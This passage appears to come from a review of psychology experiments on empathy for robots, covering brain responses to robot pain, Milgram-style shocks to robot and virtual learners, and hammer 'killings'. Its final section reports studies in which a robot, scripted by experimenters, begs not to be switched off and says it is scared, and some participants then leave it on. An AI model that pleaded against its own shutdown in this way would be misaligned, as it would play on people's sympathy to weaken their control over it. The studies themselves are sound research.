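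That conclusion requires comparing the effect of pain for a human victim with the effect for a robot. Two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so the relevant test is for an interaction, meaning whether the rise is larger for a human than for a robot. In the earlier half of the wave, the interaction had a *p*-value of 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Suzuki and colleagues call it marginal and advise caution.

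They are less cautious about the later half, where they describe the effects of pain as "identical". The interaction there had a *p*-value of 0.176. From the published test statistics, one can work out how large the two interactions were, by dividing *F* by the number of participants and taking the square root:

earlier half: √(3.58 / 15) ≈ 0.49 standard deviations

later half: √(2.03 / 15) ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

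With 15 people, an effect size has to be about 0.78 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The two effects here, 0.49 and 0.37, are both well below that and close to each other. The claim that people respond differently to humans and robots at first, but similarly later, depends on treating 0.49 as a difference and 0.37 as no difference.

The interaction between pain and type of hand was clear in one window, between 300 and 350 milliseconds at the back of the head (*p* < 0.001), though summaries of the study seldom mention it. Painful pictures of human hands produced a weaker response than harmless ones, while for robot hands pain made no significant difference. As a result, the response to a cut robot hand was stronger than the response to a cut human hand. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a knife cutting a robot looks unnatural, and that this part of the wave reflects surprise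 at unusual sights. They may well be right, but if surprise can affect one part of the recording, it is hard to be sure that the next part, 50 milliseconds later, reflects empathy.

Attention might also explain the result. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the late response to painful pictures shrinks when people aren't paying attention to the pain. In their own experiment, they kept students' attention on the pain by having them judge whether a picture was painful in occasional test trials. A larger P3 for a cut robot finger might therefore mean only that the students had noticed the knife touching it, as their task required.

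The robot pictures also had lower colour contrast, and the robot hand was larger than the human one. In a separate test, people took longer to judge whether the robot pictures showed pain. Suzuki and colleagues argue that poor visibility should have affected earlier parts of the recording, but they could not check this because they did not match the pictures. The students may also have responded to the robot hand's human shape, so a machine without fingers would be a harder test.

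After the recordings, the students rated how much pain the owner of each hand would feel and how unpleasant they found the picture. They rated painful pictures higher on both scales for both kinds of hand, but the increase was larger for human hands. On these ratings, *M* is greater than zero but smaller than *H*, a clearer result than the one from the brain waves.

Eleven years later, an experiment with faces had a different result. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* by Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), 39 students in Denver looked at photographs of ten people and ten robots, all with neutral expressions. In half of the conditions, the researchers had added a syringe whose needle dented the human's skin or cracked the robot's surface. The students rated how much pain each face was feeling, from 1 to 5, while a cap measured the oxygen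 in the blood behind their foreheads using near-infrared light, a method called fNIRS. More oxygen suggests more brain activity, but the light reaches only the outer layers of the brain, and the cap covered only the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

The brain recordings showed no significant difference between human and robot pain, but they also showed none between a face with a needle in it and a face without one. The result therefore doesn't support the media equation, because equal readings for robots and humans can be evidence of equal empathy only if the measure responds to human pain, and here it did not.

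Chin and colleagues offer several reasons for this result. The needle was a subtle cue compared with a video of someone in agony, and the variety of faces added noise. The cap could not record from the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex. It also missed the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is active when people think about what others have in mind. The researchers cite *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?*, by Wu, Zheng and colleagues, as reporting a difference in that region's response to a humanoid robot's pain.

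Even with a more responsive measure, showing equality would require enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit inside a margin set in advance. With 39 people, an experiment of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a difference half that size. Chin and colleagues report no evidence of a difference rather than claiming equality, and they call the mismatch between the brain data and the ratings a puzzle for further work. In their introduction, they say the Pleo scans found different responses to violence against humans and robots, but in their discussion they say the scans found no difference.

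The students rated faces with needles higher than faces without, and human faces higher than robot faces. The needle raised the ratings of human and robot faces by the same amount (interaction *F* = 0.00, *p* = 0.997), and human faces scored higher even when nothing was touching them. The ratings therefore don't show that the students thought a needle hurts a human more than a robot.

Suppose the average rating of untouched faces was 1.8 for humans and 1.4 for robots, and the needle raised these to 2.8 and 2.4. The human faces would score higher overall, but *H* and *M* would both be 1. On this measure, people would have responded as strongly to a needle in a robot's face as to one in a person's.

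An earlier survey by the same researchers suggests why the untouched human faces scored higher than the robots. Sixty-three people described in single words what each face was feeling. For humans with blank expressions, the most common answers were "bored", "calm" and "sad". Viewers seem to look for an emotion in a human face even when there's little to see, and they can mistake a blank stare for unhappiness. For untouched robots, the most common word was "neutral". When the needle went in, "pain" was the most common word for both, with 167 mentions for humans and 179 for robots. "Broken" was among the ten most common words only for the robots.

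Of all the experiments on watching a robot suffer, this one gives the best evidence of equally strong empathy for robots and humans, but that evidence is limited. Students rated how much pain the face was feeling, which is a measure of cognitive empathy, and they could give a cracked robot a 4 without feeling anything themselves. The wording also implied that robots have feelings, and with two seconds per picture, the quickest way to answer was probably to check for a needle. In the Japanese experiment, where students rated realistic cuts on a finer scale and without time pressure, ratings rose more for human hands than for robot hands. Perhaps people rate humans and robots differently only when the injury is vivid enough to make them wince.

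Chin and colleagues did find links between the brain data and the students' personalities. Students who scored high on the personal distress scale of the IRI had more activity over one part of the left prefrontal cortex when they saw faces with needles, and less when they saw faces without them, whether or not the face was human. A second location, nearer the middle, showed a link with personal distress only for human pain. Empathic concern was unrelated to any of the recordings. If the first result is sound, robots and humans have a similar effect on people who get upset easily, and that effect has more to do with the viewer's own comfort than with the victim. But the researchers ran 160 analyses, covering four scales, 20 measuring positions and two blood signals, and they corrected for the number of positions and not for the number of scales. In the Japanese experiment, IRI scores did not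 predict the brain responses at all.

### Does getting to know a robot help?

Most people have never owned a robot, so unfamiliarity may explain why they respond less to a robot's pain than to a person's. If so, spending time with a robot should narrow the gap. The novelty explanation for the politeness results implies the opposite, that social responses weaken as a machine becomes familiar.

In their first study, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues had already let some of the 40 participants play with Pleo for ten minutes before watching the videos. The others had never seen the robot. Playing with it made no detectable difference to their reactions. But if the two groups were the same size, the researchers were likely to detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and ten minutes is little time to grow attached to a robot.

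Cross and colleagues lent 26 students in Wales a Cozmo each for five days. Cozmo is a palm-sized robot on tracks that has a small screen for a face and recognizes the people it plays with. The students were to play with it at home for at least half an hour a day. On average they spent 192 minutes with it in total, though six of them spent less than two hours. Before and after the five days, they lay in a scanner and watched ten-second videos in which Cozmo or an actress appeared to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation to the head. When the stimulation was supposed to be painful, Cozmo rolled backwards, threw up its arms and tilted its eyes, and the actress winced and clenched her teeth.

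To find out whether the brain handles human and robot pain in the same way, and not just in the same place, the researchers used repetition suppression, the tendency of a group of nerve cells to respond less to the second of two similar events. If the same cells respond to a woman's pain and a robot's, seeing her in pain should weaken the response to a video of Cozmo in pain shown straight afterwards. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that this effect would be stronger after five days with the robot.

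They found no such change in any of the seven regions of the pain matrix they examined. The students also did not rate Cozmo's pain and pleasure as more intense than before, or feel closer to it. On a seven-point scale of how much they felt they overlapped with the robot, the median was 3 both before and after, about the same as for a stranger and well below that for a friend. Leaving out the six students who had played too little did not change the brain results.

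Across both sessions, students rated the robot's expressions as less intense than the actress's, with a median of 2.6 against 3.9 out of 5. This could be a sign of weaker empathy, but it could also reflect differences between the videos. When the researchers were choosing their material, other people rated the most painful robot video lower than the most painful one with the actress (3.25 against 4.75). *Brain Response to a Humanoid Robot* describes a similar gap for anger, joy and disgust, which viewers found less emotional on a mechanical face than on a human one, and notes that the experiment could not separate the effect of the robot's looks from the effect of its being a machine.

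The Cozmo result does not prove that familiarity makes no difference. The experiment had no control group that went without a robot. Each scanning session contained 240 showings of the same eight videos, 30 of each, and the repetition might have dulled participants' sympathy. If this dulling carried over to the second session, it could have hidden an increase in sympathy from the days at home with the robot. The first session also opened with a promotional film presenting Cozmo as a robot with personality, which may have influenced the "before" measurement. With 26 participants, the study could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

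Manzi and colleagues suspect that familiarity weakens the brain's automatic response to a robot, which they think belongs to the first encounter and fades once people learn what the machine can't do. One of Cross's secondary analyses weakly supports this. In a brain region that processes touch, activity rose less from the first session to the second for the robot than for the actress. The effect was small and covered pleasure as well as pain, and Cross and colleagues want to see it replicated. Five days with a robot didn't noticeably increase people's empathy for it, and whether their empathy decreased is an open question.

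### Robots, animals and things

Cozmo looks like a small forklift truck and Pleo looks like a pet, so results from either may reflect how people respond to forklifts or pets more than how they respond to robots in general. Experiments that compare several kinds of victim support this.

Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues (2021), in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?*, showed university students video clips of each being mistreated. An earlier paper from the project, *Degrees of Empathy* by Sarrica (2019), reported the viewers' own emotions. They felt little or nothing for objects. Robots that looked more human evoked emotions similar to those for human victims, and robots that looked more like animals fell about halfway between humans and objects. Real animals evoked the strongest emotions. Students felt sadder, sorrier, more aroused and less in control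 when they watched an animal being mistreated than when they watched a person being mistreated.

This should change how we read "similar to humans". If a mistreated animal upsets people more than a mistreated human does, these viewers could feel more sympathy than they felt for the human victims in the clips. Perhaps the students saw through the staging, or assumed that adults can look after themselves. The order of the robots is also odd, given that the animals they resembled scored so high. It suggests that a robot shaped like an animal doesn't get as much sympathy as the animal would. But the clips differed in what happened as well as in who the victim was, and an ordering from one convenience sample of students may depend on the particular clips.

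The 2021 paper compared the students' cognitive empathy with the earlier results on their own feelings. What the students felt did not always match what they thought the victim was going through, and the match varied with their familiarity with everyday robotic devices. This fits the interpretation of the needle experiment that students could attribute pain to a robot without sharing it. People should also be able to feel bad for a machine that they believe feels nothing.

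Seeing a robot mistreated can also change what people believe about it. In *This robot stinks!*, people who had seen the robot treated badly thought it more capable of emotion than people who had seen it treated neutrally, although both groups rated it well below a human. So when people who pity a robot also believe it has feelings, watching the abuse may have caused both, rather than the belief causing the pity.

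*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) collected viewers' comments on videos of people abusing different robots, and reports that empathy grew with the robot's resemblance to a human. Viewers discussed a spider-like robot largely in technical terms, with brief moments of sympathy that the researchers call irrational. A four-legged robot reminded them of a defenceless animal or a child. One viewer of a more human-like machine imagined "a small child being bullied". But the more a robot resembled a living thing, the more viewers commented on the people in the video and what sort of person would do this. Some viewers reported disgust and shame at the humans' behaviour.

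Dourish's objection to Reeves and Nass applies here, and a rating scale that measures only how upset the viewer is cannot answer it. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* could distinguish disgust at the bully from sympathy for the victim because it let people explain their reactions.

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 clips of varying brutality, in which either a human or a robot suffered the same behaviour, and asked how acceptable, violent, abusive and deliberately harmful it was. They found no significant difference between human and robot victims in how moral people thought the abuse was. The players in the Cyberball experiment, by contrast, did not blame the human who excluded the agent. But Bartneck and Keijsers didn't ask whether participants felt sorry for the robot, and people can condemn a man for kicking a machine because of what it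 suggests about him.

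## Electric shocks given to a robot and to a virtual person

The viewers in those experiments watched someone else hurt a robot. Other researchers have told participants to give electric shocks to a robot or a computer-generated woman, or to smash a small robot with a hammer. Unlike the viewers, these participants could refuse, but those who felt bad about the task often did it anyway.

### Milgram's procedure

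The shock experiments copy a procedure that the psychologist Stanley Milgram used at Yale in 1961 and 1962. The participant plays a teacher who tests another person, the learner, on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, the teacher must give the learner an electric shock, each stronger than the last. The shocks are fake and the learner is an actor, but the teacher doesn't know this. If the teacher wants to stop, the experimenter urges him on with up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue." The session ends when the teacher still refuses after the fourth, or when he reaches the top of the scale at 450 volts.

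Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported that 26 of 40 participants pressed all 30 switches on a shock generator with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". He ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed fully.

Obedience fell as the learner came closer. When he sat in another room and did not cry out, 26 of 40 teachers continued to the highest shock, and 25 did when they could hear him scream. The number fell to 16 when both were in the same room, and to 12 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. The same-room version, which Milgram called "Proximity", is the natural comparison for a robot that sits on the table in front of the participant.

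### Twenty people and a robot learner

Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues put a robot in the learner's place fifteen years before his study of people's moral judgements about abuse videos. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people abuse robots as much as they abuse other people, as the media equation would imply if it held completely. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes the experiment again and adds a second one.

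Twenty students and employees of the technical university in Eindhoven each sat facing a robot wired to a console for setting the voltage. The experimenter told them that the robot had a new "emotional learning algorithm" that was sensitive to electricity. They were to teach it 20 word combinations and give it a shock for every mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, even if the robot refused to continue. The robot could show emotions on its face and shake its arms, and it moved more violently as the voltage rose. In a synthesized voice, it said "Please, please stop", that its circuits could not handle the voltage, and that the shocks were hurting it. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

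All 20 participants went to 450 volts. The researchers wrote that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging always got them to continue. They concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people, and that the media equation therefore has its limits.

### How far the comparison with Milgram holds

Twenty is a small number, so it is worth checking how high the true refusal rate could be. If each person refuses with probability *p*, the chance that none of 20 refuses is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

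*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Seeing no refusals among 20 people is compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 14%. In Milgram's same-room version, 24 of 40 people (60%) refused. At that rate, the probability of seeing no refusals among 20 people would be about one in 90 million, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap.

However, something other than the robot might explain the difference in results. The human figures come from members of the American public in the early 1960s, and the robot figures come from people at a Dutch university more than forty years later. The procedures also differed. Participants in Eindhoven knew from the start that they should continue if the robot refused, so they may have seen its protests as part of the test. The story about the algorithm also gave the shocks a purpose that makes more sense for a robot than for a person.

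Obedience in Milgram's experiments depended heavily on the procedure. Among the versions that Haslam and colleagues list, full obedience ranged from 1 participant in 40, when participants could choose the voltage, to 37 in 40, when someone else gave the shocks and the participant only read out the words. All of these versions used a human learner, yet obedience varied more among them than it did between the human and the robot learner.

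More recent experiments with a human learner stop at a much lower voltage. In the Polish experiment *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 4 of 40 participants refused to go as far as 150 volts, as did 9 of another 40 who had first taught the learner the material. So some present-day Europeans refuse at voltages where no one refused to shock the robot. But we can't tell how many of the others would have gone on to 450 volts, and the combined refusal rate of 16% is much closer to the robot result than Milgram's 60% is.

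There is also a dispute about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. According to The Psychologist, Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 interviews with participants and found that 72% of the obedient ones said the learner had not really been harmed. Gina Perry, quoted in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), argues that participants made commonsense judgements and that the scenario convinced some more than others. Niemi, Machery and Doris reply in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that those who obeyed reported about as much belief as those who refused. Participants who went up to 450 volts also had an obvious motive to say afterwards that they had known the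 shocks were harmless.

People who suspect the shocks are fake have less reason to stop. If many of Milgram's participants suspected this, more than 60% of people who were sure they were hurting a man would have refused, and the true gap in refusal rates between man and robot would be wider than it looks.

The experimenter also urged Milgram's participants to continue, using four set phrases rather than the three in the robot study, so the urging is a weaker objection to the comparison than it first seems. But the 20 participants who obeyed in the robot study did so under pressure, so their obedience doesn't show that people are indifferent to a robot's pleas, just as the 16 who obeyed in Milgram's study don't show that people are indifferent to a man's.

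Bartneck and Hu acknowledge another problem, a ceiling effect. Since everyone reached the highest voltage, nobody knows how much further they would have gone. The voltage also can't show whether the robot's pleading made it harder for people to continue, since twenty people would presumably have given a toaster 450 volts too. The number of times the experimenter had to urge each person might have shown this, but neither report gives it.

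### Killing a robot with a hammer

To avoid the ceiling effect, Bartneck and Hu tried something worse than a shock. They asked 25 design students to "kill" a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy robot that moves towards light. The robot followed a flashlight well for some students, but for the others the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors, so it kept veering to one side and seemed stupid.

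Each student played with the robot for three minutes. A laptop that was supposedly analysing the robot's behaviour then reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and said that the student must kill the robot at once, or it might pass its genes on to the next generation. If the student hesitated, the experimenter repeated that this was absolutely necessary for the study, and stopped only after three refusals in a row. All 25 robots were at least scratched.

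Students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one (*p* = 0.045). If people spare a machine that seems cleverer, they are not treating it simply as a disposable object. But Bartneck and Hu acknowledge several flaws that leave little support for this conclusion.

The researchers had planned to measure how long each student hesitated, but the camera recorded no sound for two thirds of them. During the sessions, they also noticed that women seemed to destroy the robots differently from men, so they added gender to the analysis, which left only five or six people in each group. The reported group sizes add up to 22, not 25. The smart and stupid robots did not differ significantly in how badly they were damaged, and students who hit more often did not break their robot into more pieces.

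It is also unclear how to interpret the blows. Someone might strike once, hard, as a mercy killing, or tap lightly many times to do as little damage as possible or because they rarely use a hammer. People may also be reluctant to smash a robot that seems clever just because it seems expensive.

Bartneck and Hu also report that they could identify which robot a student had faced from the hits and pieces in 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But 14 of the 25 students had the smart robot, so always guessing "smart" would have been right 56% of the time. Bartneck and Hu also appear to have tested the prediction on the same 25 students they used to derive it, which makes any such prediction look more accurate than it is.

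One student did not like having to kill "the poor boy", another called the robot innocent, and a third exclaimed "This is inhumane!" In the few usable videos, almost everyone giggled or laughed. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, and take it as a sign that the students felt torn. That may be right, but the students may also have found it funny to smash a toy bug because of its genes. In their later paper, Bartneck and Keijsers concede that the experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse, since the students had explicit instructions to destroy the robots.

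Later researchers timed the hesitation that Bartneck and Hu did not record. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, found that people with a strong tendency towards empathic concern hesitated longer before striking a robot, and that the link was stronger when the robot was introduced with a story. This is better evidence of empathy than a count of hammer blows, because compassionate people would not obviously worry more about the cost of the robot. Because people can hesitate for many reasons, Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, told participants to hit a humanoid robot, stopped them once they had stood up to do it, and interviewed them about what they were thinking and feeling.

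### A virtual woman whom nobody took for real

Participants in Eindhoven could wonder whether the robot's new algorithm made it feel something. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed that doubt by telling their 34 participants, who were staff and students at University College London, that the learner was a virtual character. They wanted to know whether people would respond as if the situation were real even when they knew for certain that it was not.

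Participants sat in a room-sized projection system that showed a life-sized virtual woman behind a partition. A real box stood in front of them, with a voltage dial and a shock button that buzzed when they pressed it. The woman answered 20 of 32 questions wrongly, so a participant who stayed to the end gave her 20 shocks. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her throughout. She showed increasing discomfort, protested that she had "never agreed to this" and demanded to stop. At the second-last shock her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 participants saw her only during a brief introduction. After that her answers appeared as text, and she did not protest.

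The experimenter sat beside the participants but, unlike Milgram's, did not insist that they continue. When they asked what to do, he told them that continuing was best for the experiment but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

All 11 participants in the text group gave every shock, though one had wanted to stop. Of the 23 who saw and heard the woman, 17 gave every shock. (Bartneck and Hu gave this as 17 of 20 but corrected the error in an addition to their paper.) Three stopped after the 19th shock, when she seemed to have lost consciousness, and the other three stopped after the 18th, 16th and 9th. Twelve of the 23, including the six who stopped, said they had wanted to stop. Everyone who had wanted to stop said the reason was their negative feelings about what was happening.

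The difference between the groups in wanting to stop is statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). Five of the 12 knew Milgram's study well and might have learned from it what a decent person does in this situation, but this knowledge had no significant effect. The difference in actually stopping, six people in one group and none in the other, is less convincing, because by Fisher's exact test a difference at least that unlikely would arise by chance about 15% of the time. On the other hand, Slater and colleagues report that only about five of the hundreds of people in their earlier virtual reality experiments had withdrawn, always because of simulator sickness. They also excluded from the analysis, without explaining why, one person who had stopped after five shocks. With that person included, 7 of 24 would have stopped.

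The physiological recordings fit what participants said. In the group that saw and heard the woman, average heart rate rose from 70.2 beats per minute at rest to 74.4 early in the test and 78.0 at the end. In the text group, it rose from 77.7 to 82.0, then fell to 78.7. Starting the test raised average heart rate in both groups, but only the group that faced her protests became more aroused as it went on. Because the text group had a higher resting rate, the two groups finished at almost the same rate, so the evidence comes entirely from how the rates changed.

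Skin conductance gives a clearer result. Around each shock, participants who could see and hear the woman had brief jumps in skin conductance more often than the text group (*p* = 0.012), after adjusting for each person's rate at rest. The overall level of skin conductance was similar in the two groups for the first shocks but differed for the later ones, when she was protesting hard. Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so neither the button nor the buzz can explain the difference.

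Participants also behaved as if she might be in trouble. When she failed to answer the 28th question, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of those who could see her read out the question again. One called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter, apparently worried, that she wasn't answering. Slater and colleagues see this as care for her. Some of it may be social habit rather than empathy, since people normally wait and repeat themselves when someone in front of them doesn't reply, whether or not they are about to give a shock.

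The two groups differed in three ways at once: the text group couldn't see the woman, couldn't hear her and got no protests from her. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. Their experiment doesn't contradict Reeves and Nass's claim that plain text is enough to trigger social responses, because the text gave people no sign of distress to respond to.

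### Concern for the learner, or discomfort with the screaming

People upset by a screaming woman may feel sorry for her or want the noise to stop. Two later experiments with virtual learners investigated this further, and their results suggest different answers.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, looked for signs that participants tried to help the learner. Two participants in 2006 had admitted to stressing the correct word while reading out the options. In the new experiment, 40 male students gave shocks to a virtual man, and the researchers measured how much louder the students read the correct word than the others. Because the correct word appeared in capital letters, which people may stress anyway, 20 other men read the same lists in the same virtual room with no learner and no shocks.

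These controls read the correct word 3.9 decibels louder than the rest, so much of the emphasis came from the capitals. The students who had a learner emphasized the word more. The researchers had asked half of these students beforehand to think about what is good about science, and the other half to think about being a student. The science group's emphasis was 3.3 decibels stronger than the controls' (95% interval 0.4 to 6.2), and the student group's was 1.9 decibels stronger (−1.0 to 4.7). Both groups also waited longer before the last two shocks than before the others.

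Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that participants tried to spare the learner even as they went on shocking him. They argue mainly against Milgram's theory that obedient people become so absorbed in carrying out orders that they stop paying attention to the victim. But the control group had no listener as well as no victim. People tend to stress the important word when they speak to someone, and a teacher might do so without thinking about shocks. A group that read the words to a virtual learner without shocking him would have helped show whether participants stressed words to spare him or just to teach him.

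*Virtual milgram* (2009) concludes that seeing a virtual person in pain produced distress about oneself rather than concern for her. In the experiment, 16 women lay in an fMRI scanner and gave shocks to a version of Slater's virtual learner. Watching her in pain increased activity in the amygdala and other regions that process emotion, but not in the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula, which belong to the pain matrix. Women who scored higher on the personal distress or fantasy scales of the IRI had more activity in some of the emotional regions. Scores for empathic concern did not predict activity in any region the researchers examined.

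They rightly call their findings exploratory. With 16 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.65 or stronger, even at the ordinary significance threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate link with empathic concern. The interviews afterwards raise a further doubt about whether participants felt pity, because most of the women said that the learner's expression conveyed anger. Many people would find it unpleasant to be shouted at angrily without feeling sorry for the person shouting.

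Participants probably felt both discomfort and concern for the learner. Discomfort explains the racing hearts and the wish to stop quite well. It explains less well why two people in 2006 tried to slip the learner the right answers, although fewer mistakes would also have meant hearing fewer screams.

### Distress without restraint

| Experiment | Learner | How the experimenter responded to reluctance | Gave every shock |
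|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, same-room version | A man (an actor) | Up to four set phrases | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Bartneck and colleagues | A robot on the table | Urged them on up to three times | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Slater and colleagues | A virtual woman, seen and heard | Encouraged them to continue but said they could stop | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Slater and colleagues | Text answers, no protests | Same as above | 11 of 11 (100%) |
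| Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues | A virtual man, seen and heard | "Please continue", then asked if they wanted to quit | 34 of 40 (85%) |

Participants went to the end more often with every artificial learner than with Milgram's actor, even in London, where the experimenters put much less pressure on them. The experiments also differ in country, decade, instructions and how violently the learner protested, so no single comparison in the table isolates the effect of an artificial learner. But the London experiments partly answer the objection that pressure produced the robot result. If people responded as strongly to a virtual victim as to a human one, we would expect them to refuse more often than Milgram's participants when the experimenter lets them stop, but they refused less often.

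Their distress did not disappear in the same way. About half of those who saw and heard the virtual woman wanted to stop, although they knew there was nobody to hurt, and all of them reported negative feelings afterwards. Many said their own reactions had surprised them. This supports Reeves and Nass's claim that people's responses to media persist even when they know better. The evidence is more direct than that from the politeness experiment, because the researchers had stated outright that the victim was not real.

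Knowing that the woman was virtual did affect what people did, however. Some participants told Slater and colleagues that they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening, and that they could only go on giving shocks on that basis. Milgram's obedient participants gave much the same reason in their interviews, saying that the learner was not really being harmed, but in the London study participants knew from the start that this was true. Their own unease was the only reason they had to stop, whereas someone who believes that a man is suffering also has his suffering to consider. Most of them put up with the unease for ten minutes.

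Slater and colleagues describe this as a split between explicit knowledge that nobody is in pain and implicit knowledge that one's actions are making someone suffer. But a single response, weaker than the response to a real person, would produce the same results. They report that reactions resembled those in Milgram's laboratory at a lower intensity, and that the virtual learner protested less violently than Milgram's actor. One participant said he wasn't too upset because she did not scream at him and insult him. Perhaps people refuse once their distress passes a certain point, whoever the victim is, and fewer people reach that point with a virtual woman. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who were equally distressed, some by a virtual learner and some by a man they believed they were hurting. No ethics committee would now allow researchers to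 make people believe they were hurting a real man.

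## A robot that asks not to be switched off

The shock and hammer experiments had people do things to machines that hardly anyone does in ordinary life, in most cases with an experimenter urging them on. By contrast, people switch off lamps, phones and computers every day, and this normally does no damage. Reluctance to switch off a robot is therefore unlikely to come from distaste for violence or worry about the robot's price.

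Switching off a robot has no ordinary counterpart between people. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, note that the only equivalents that come to mind are killing someone and putting someone to sleep. The CASA method of repeating a study of human interaction with a machine in one person's place therefore doesn't work here, because there are no earlier findings on how people switch each other off. An experiment can show that a robot's behaviour changes how people treat it, but not that they treat it as they would a person, because researchers can't run the same experiment with a person in the robot's place.

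### Erasing a robot cat

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its title from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut disconnects it. Participants, mostly from the technical university in Eindhoven, spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind in partnership with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. The robot made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

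Participants read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room. The robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" To switch it off, participants had to turn a dial, which gradually slowed the robot's speech. Turning the dial back sped the speech up again.

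All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. The average was 15.3 seconds for a robot that was only intelligent and 17.7 for one that was only agreeable. An NPR report on WGBH's website describes participants arguing with the robot and apologizing to it. One woman told it, "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" but left it on a while longer.

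The widely quoted threefold difference rests on very few people. The slowest group had eight members, and their times had a standard deviation of 23.1 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval for their average is

34.5 ± 2.36 × 23.1 / √8 ≈ 34.5 ± 19.3,

or about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues themselves advise great care with the results.

The researchers think participants were returning a favour to a helpful partner. That would make sense only if being switched off seemed bad for the robot, and so only if the robot seemed alive to some degree. But since the robot faced erasure, participants may simply have been more reluctant to delete a program that played Mastermind well than one that played badly. That doesn't explain why they also took longer to switch off a polite robot. They may have been more willing to let a polite partner finish speaking, which would have affected the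 results because the researchers timed them from the order until the dial reached "off", including any time they spent listening. Since the robot begged in all four conditions, the experiment can't show whether the begging made any difference.

The participants were alone in the room, and nobody pressed them to switch the robot off after the first order. They were free to leave it on, although people who have read that they "would have to" do something may not feel free. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* wrongly reported that an observing scientist forced everyone to switch the robot off.

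### A free choice

Horstmann and her colleagues gave people an explicit choice about whether to switch off a robot. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, believing they were testing a new algorithm. Participants planned a week's activities by showing the robot cards, then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot.

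Some participants had a social conversation with the robot, which joked, talked about its likes and dislikes, and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. The rest had a functional conversation, in which the robot only confirmed each answer and moved on. At the end, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In about half of the sessions the robot stayed silent. In the others it cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

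Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on and the other 30 tried to switch it off. Only one of the 42 people whose robot did not object left it on. The objection clearly had an effect, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 19% to 45%. The style of the conversation had no significant effect on the decision.

| Conversation | Robot's reaction | Left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
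|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Objected | 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Social | Silent | None | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | Objected | 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | Silent | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reported that more than a third of 22 people left the functional robot on when it objected. The exact split of eight and five in the table is the one that fits the published average times.

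### Pity, respect, surprise or doubt

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one mentioned being surprised by the robot's behaviour.

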